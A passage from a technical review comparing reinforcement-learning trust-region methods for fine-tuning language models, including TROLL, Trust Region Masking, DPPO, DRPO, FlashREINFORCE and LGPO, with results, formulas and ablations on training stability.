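| PPO, with a critic | 50.8 | 59.1 | 31.9 | 34.9 |
| GSPO | 0.0 | 58.0 | 12.7 | 33.3 |
| REINFORCE++ | 52.0 | 57.8 | 31.1 | 34.4 |

TROLL scored higher than clipping in nine of the ten comparisons, though by only one point for Qwen3-8B with GRPO. The two largest gains were with GSPO, where the clipped runs diverged. For code generation, TROLL scored 7 to 18 points higher than clipping across Qwen3 models of different sizes.

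TROLL projected about the same share of tokens as clipping clipped, so restraining more tokens doesn't explain its success. The success may come from which tokens it restrained or how it restrained them.

Cutting the maximum number of tracked tokens from K = 64 to K = 16 made training worse, which Becker and colleagues attribute to poor estimates of the full distribution. Raising it to 256 added overhead without improving results. A tighter KL limit slowed training but led to the same final accuracy, while a looser one reduced final accuracy.

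### Dropping whole responses

Trust Region Masking is based on the argument that a large shift at one token makes the rest of the response unrepresentative of the new policy, so removing that token's gradient isn't enough. The training software computes the exact KL over the vocabulary at every position, using its own logits and those stored from the generating software. The method drops any response whose largest KL exceeds a threshold. It still divides the gradient by the full batch size, so the remaining responses gain no weight.

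Storing the full-vocabulary logits for a single Qwen3 response of 16,384 tokens would take about 5 gigabytes at two bytes per logit. Li, Liu and colleagues therefore also give a version for when full logits aren't available, which averages r − 1 − log r over the sampled tokens. Its expected value is exactly the full KL. In the severe toy update, one draw in five is *guess*, which contributes 11.2, while a draw of *factor* contributes only 0.005. Averaged over many fresh draws, this estimate includes the movement that a binary divergence leaves out.

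The experiments trained Qwen3-8B-Base with GRPO on the DAPO problems. With PPO's clip, the gap between the two programs' log-probabilities grew, the score on the 2025 AIME fell, and the results were worse than with no clip. With Trust Region Masking, the gap stayed small and the score kept improving. Either a limit of 0.05 on the largest KL in a response or a limit of 0.001 on the average KL was enough. When the limits were doubled, each failed alone but the two worked together, because the limit on the largest KL catches isolated jumps and the limit on the average catches slow drift.

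These runs compare Trust Region Masking with clipping, which differ in two ways. Trust Region Masking uses the whole vocabulary to decide whether to drop an entire response, while clipping uses only the sampled token to decide whether to drop that token's gradient, so the experiments can't separate the effects of the two differences.

Li, Liu and colleagues explain that the method doesn't restore a trust region either, because dropping a response changes neither policy. The improvement bounds apply only if the KL is within the threshold at every state the old policy can reach, and in that case there is nothing to drop. The researchers suggest treating the share of accepted responses as a test of this assumption and keeping it above 70%. They also prove a bound that doesn't need the assumption, but it subtracts the share of dropped responses from the guaranteed gain. With rewards between 0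 and 1, dropping 30% of responses subtracts 0.3, which is more than almost any update could gain.

Longer responses also have more chances to break the rule. If each token had a 0.01% chance of exceeding the limit, the method would drop about 10% of 1,000-token responses and 81% of 16,384-token responses.

### Why more tokens helped the projection and not the mask

DPPO did as well with one tracked token as with 21, while TROLL did worse with 16 than with 64. These results are consistent because the two methods use the extra probabilities differently. DPPO uses them to decide whether to mask one token's gradient, and a rough estimate often leads to the same decision as an exact one. TROLL uses them to build the distribution that the model trains toward, so an error in any tracked probability becomes an error in the target.

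The methods also treat the remaining tokens differently. DPPO merges them and keeps their total probability. TROLL replaces each one's probability with a tiny fixed value and rescales the tracked tokens to hold almost all the probability. Suppose the tracked tokens hold 0.95 of the probability before an update and 0.98 after it, with their proportions unchanged. After rescaling, the two distributions are identical, so TROLL measures no change, while a top-K divergence gives a TV of 0.03. With K = 16, this error is largest at uncertain positions, where the tokens beyond the sixteenth can hold a substantial share of the probability. The worse result at K = 16 therefore shows that a projection needs nearly all the probability as input, not that movement among unsampled tokens had been hurting PPO.

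Among these methods, only DPPO's top-20 ablation tests coverage fairly, because it changes only the number of tokens compared. TROLL also changes the gradient, since tokens over the limit still contribute to it and the penalty pulls the model toward the old policy. A version of TROLL that projected the merged two-category distribution would separate the effect of coverage from the effect of these gradient changes, but Becker and colleagues didn't test one.

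The mismatch between the generating and training software is a second confound. All three methods measure change from the distribution that generated the responses, and DPPO became unstable when it used recomputed probabilities instead. The methods may work partly by keeping numerical error from growing over time, which has little to do with how a policy update divides probability among tokens.

The thresholds also complicate the comparison because a divergence limit of 0.05 and a clip range of 0.2 aren't equally strict. The larger DPPO runs compared each mask with only one clip setting. A later sensitivity test on the 30-billion-parameter model varied GRPO's upper limit, and every DPPO setting beat every GRPO setting. But the test kept the lower limit at 0.8, and the relaxation experiment had found that the lower limit mattered more for speed.

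None of these comparisons measured how much probability moved among unsampled tokens under PPO, or whether a new method reduced that movement. Qi and colleagues tracked the mean of |π − μ| for sampled tokens, and Li, Liu and colleagues tracked the gap in average log-probability.

### Correction without extra coverage

A hard mask can stop a token from moving further but can't bring it back. *Rethinking the Divergence Regularization in LLM RL* makes this criticism of DPPO and replaces the mask with a smooth penalty, in a method called divergence regularized policy optimization (DRPO). Each sampled token's gradient gets the weight

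$$1-\operatorname{sign}\!\big(A(r-1)\big)\,\frac{|\pi-\mu|}{\delta}$$

Suppose δ is 0.2 and the token *factor* has a positive advantage and a starting probability of 0.5. When its probability reaches 0.6, the gradient has half its usual strength. At 0.7 the gradient is zero, and at 0.8 it has reversed and pushes the probability down. If other updates had cut the probability to 0.4, the gradient would push it up with 1.5 times its usual strength.

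In six settings, with models of 1.5 to 35 billion parameters and different numerical precisions, DRPO matched or beat the best accuracy of the other methods. DPPO was stable on the 30-billion-parameter model but often learned more slowly and ended with lower accuracy. A variant that kept DPPO's full-strength gradients inside the limit and used DRPO's weights only outside it did about as well as DRPO, so most of the gain came from the correction outside the limit. DRPO uses the same two probabilities per token as PPO, so some of TROLL's advantage over clipping probably also comes from correction.

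It is somewhat unclear how strong the correction was. The experiments used a "regularization threshold" of 12.5, which could be the penalty's coefficient, 1/(2δ), or δ itself. If it is the coefficient, δ is 0.04. If it is δ, the weight could never go below 0.92, so the gradient would never reverse.

The same experiments included runs with no limit on policy change. These did well in some settings, occasionally better than runs with a hard mask or a ratio limit, but in three of the six settings their accuracy later dropped. On Qwen3-4B-Base, it fell from 25% to 17%.

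DRPO's weight depends only on the sampled token. If an update moved all the probability of *guess* to *expand* and left *factor* at 0.5, the weight when *factor* is sampled would be exactly 1.

### A whole-response gate with binary KL

*FlashREINFORCE* (Hu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) came close to separating the two features of Trust Region Masking. Its method trains without clipping on one response per prompt, generated by a policy several updates old. It drops a response if the response's average binary KL exceeds a threshold. Like Trust Region Masking, it evaluates whole responses, but it uses only the sampled tokens' probabilities.

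They trained Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B with a threshold of 0.001, applied either to each response's average or to each token separately:

| Unit dropped | Steps | Score on AMC 2023, peak and final (%) | Final training reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| whole response | 2,160 | 55.6, then 53.1 | 0.23 |
| single token | 1,237 | 51.9, then 26.3 | 0.01 |

The entropy of the token-level run rose from 0.37 to 5.6, meaning the model had started to write nearly random text. Dropping whole responses worked with the same binary measure that failed when used to drop single tokens, so a rule of this kind can be stable without covering the full vocabulary.

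This comparison isn't evidence against DPPO, though, because the token-level rule here was much harsher. It dropped a token whenever its binary KL was over the limit, even if the gradient would have moved the ratio back toward 1. The limit was also 50 times tighter than DPPO's. At an old probability of 0.5, a change of about 0.02 would exceed it.

Hu and colleagues compared longer runs of the 1.5-billion-parameter DeepSeek model with and without the gate. After about 5,900 updates, average accuracy on the 2024 and 2025 AIME was 33.7% with the gate and 30.6% without it. The average binary KL was similar, at 0.00090 and 0.00095. On Qwen3-30B-A3B, a version without the gate still used its tools and scored about as well as the gated versions after 1,000 updates. The gate seems to help most over long runs, and even then it can drop very few responses. In the Qwen2.5-Math runs, a threshold of 0.003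 dropped only 0.13% of them. Hu and colleagues list measures that also track unsampled tokens as future work.

### Stability without an old policy

A method can also keep training stable without measuring any change. Zhang, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Is the Importance Ratio Necessary for Stable Reinforcement Learning in LLMs?*, studied training with one gradient step per batch, where clipping never acts. They trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct on Countdown, a task of combining given numbers with arithmetic to reach a target. GRPO improved at first and then collapsed, even with a small penalty for moving away from the original model.

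Their method, likelihood-gated policy optimization (LGPO), drops responses that are too predictable under the current policy, meaning those whose tokens have an average log-probability above −0.15. That threshold corresponds to a typical token probability of about 0.86. With this gate, single-step training stayed stable.

The rule rests on a theorem about the smallest KL that can accompany a small change in one token's probability. If the probability p changes by d, that minimum is approximately

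$$\frac{d^2}{2\,p\,(1-p)}$$

The same change in p therefore produces about 25 times as much KL at p = 0.99 as at p = 0.5. This is the binary KL for small changes, so the theorem also doesn't account for movement of probability among the other tokens.

Ablations show that it matters which responses are dropped. Dropping the same share of responses at random led to collapse within 100 steps. Dropping predictable responses only when they had a positive advantage also led to collapse, so those with a negative advantage had to be dropped too. This agrees with what Qi and colleagues found about penalized tokens. On Countdown, the gate removed 24.7% of all training tokens. Of these, 48.9% had an advantage of zero and would have contributed nothing, 45.1% had a negative advantage, and 6.1% had a positive one.

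Extending PPO's test to all 151,936 tokens wouldn't have triggered clipping in the single-step training that collapsed. Before the only step on each batch, the old and new policies are the same apart from numerical mismatch, so a KL over the full vocabulary would be close to zero, just as the sampled token's ratio is close to 1. Zhang, Kim and colleagues tested only models of 1.5 and 3 billion parameters, and only one strength for the penalty toward the original model. With several steps per batch, where GRPO was stable, the two methods performed about equally well. Average accuracy on four mathematics benchmarks was 26.0% with LGPO and 25.5% with GRPO for the larger model, and 34.0% and 33.0% for the smaller one.
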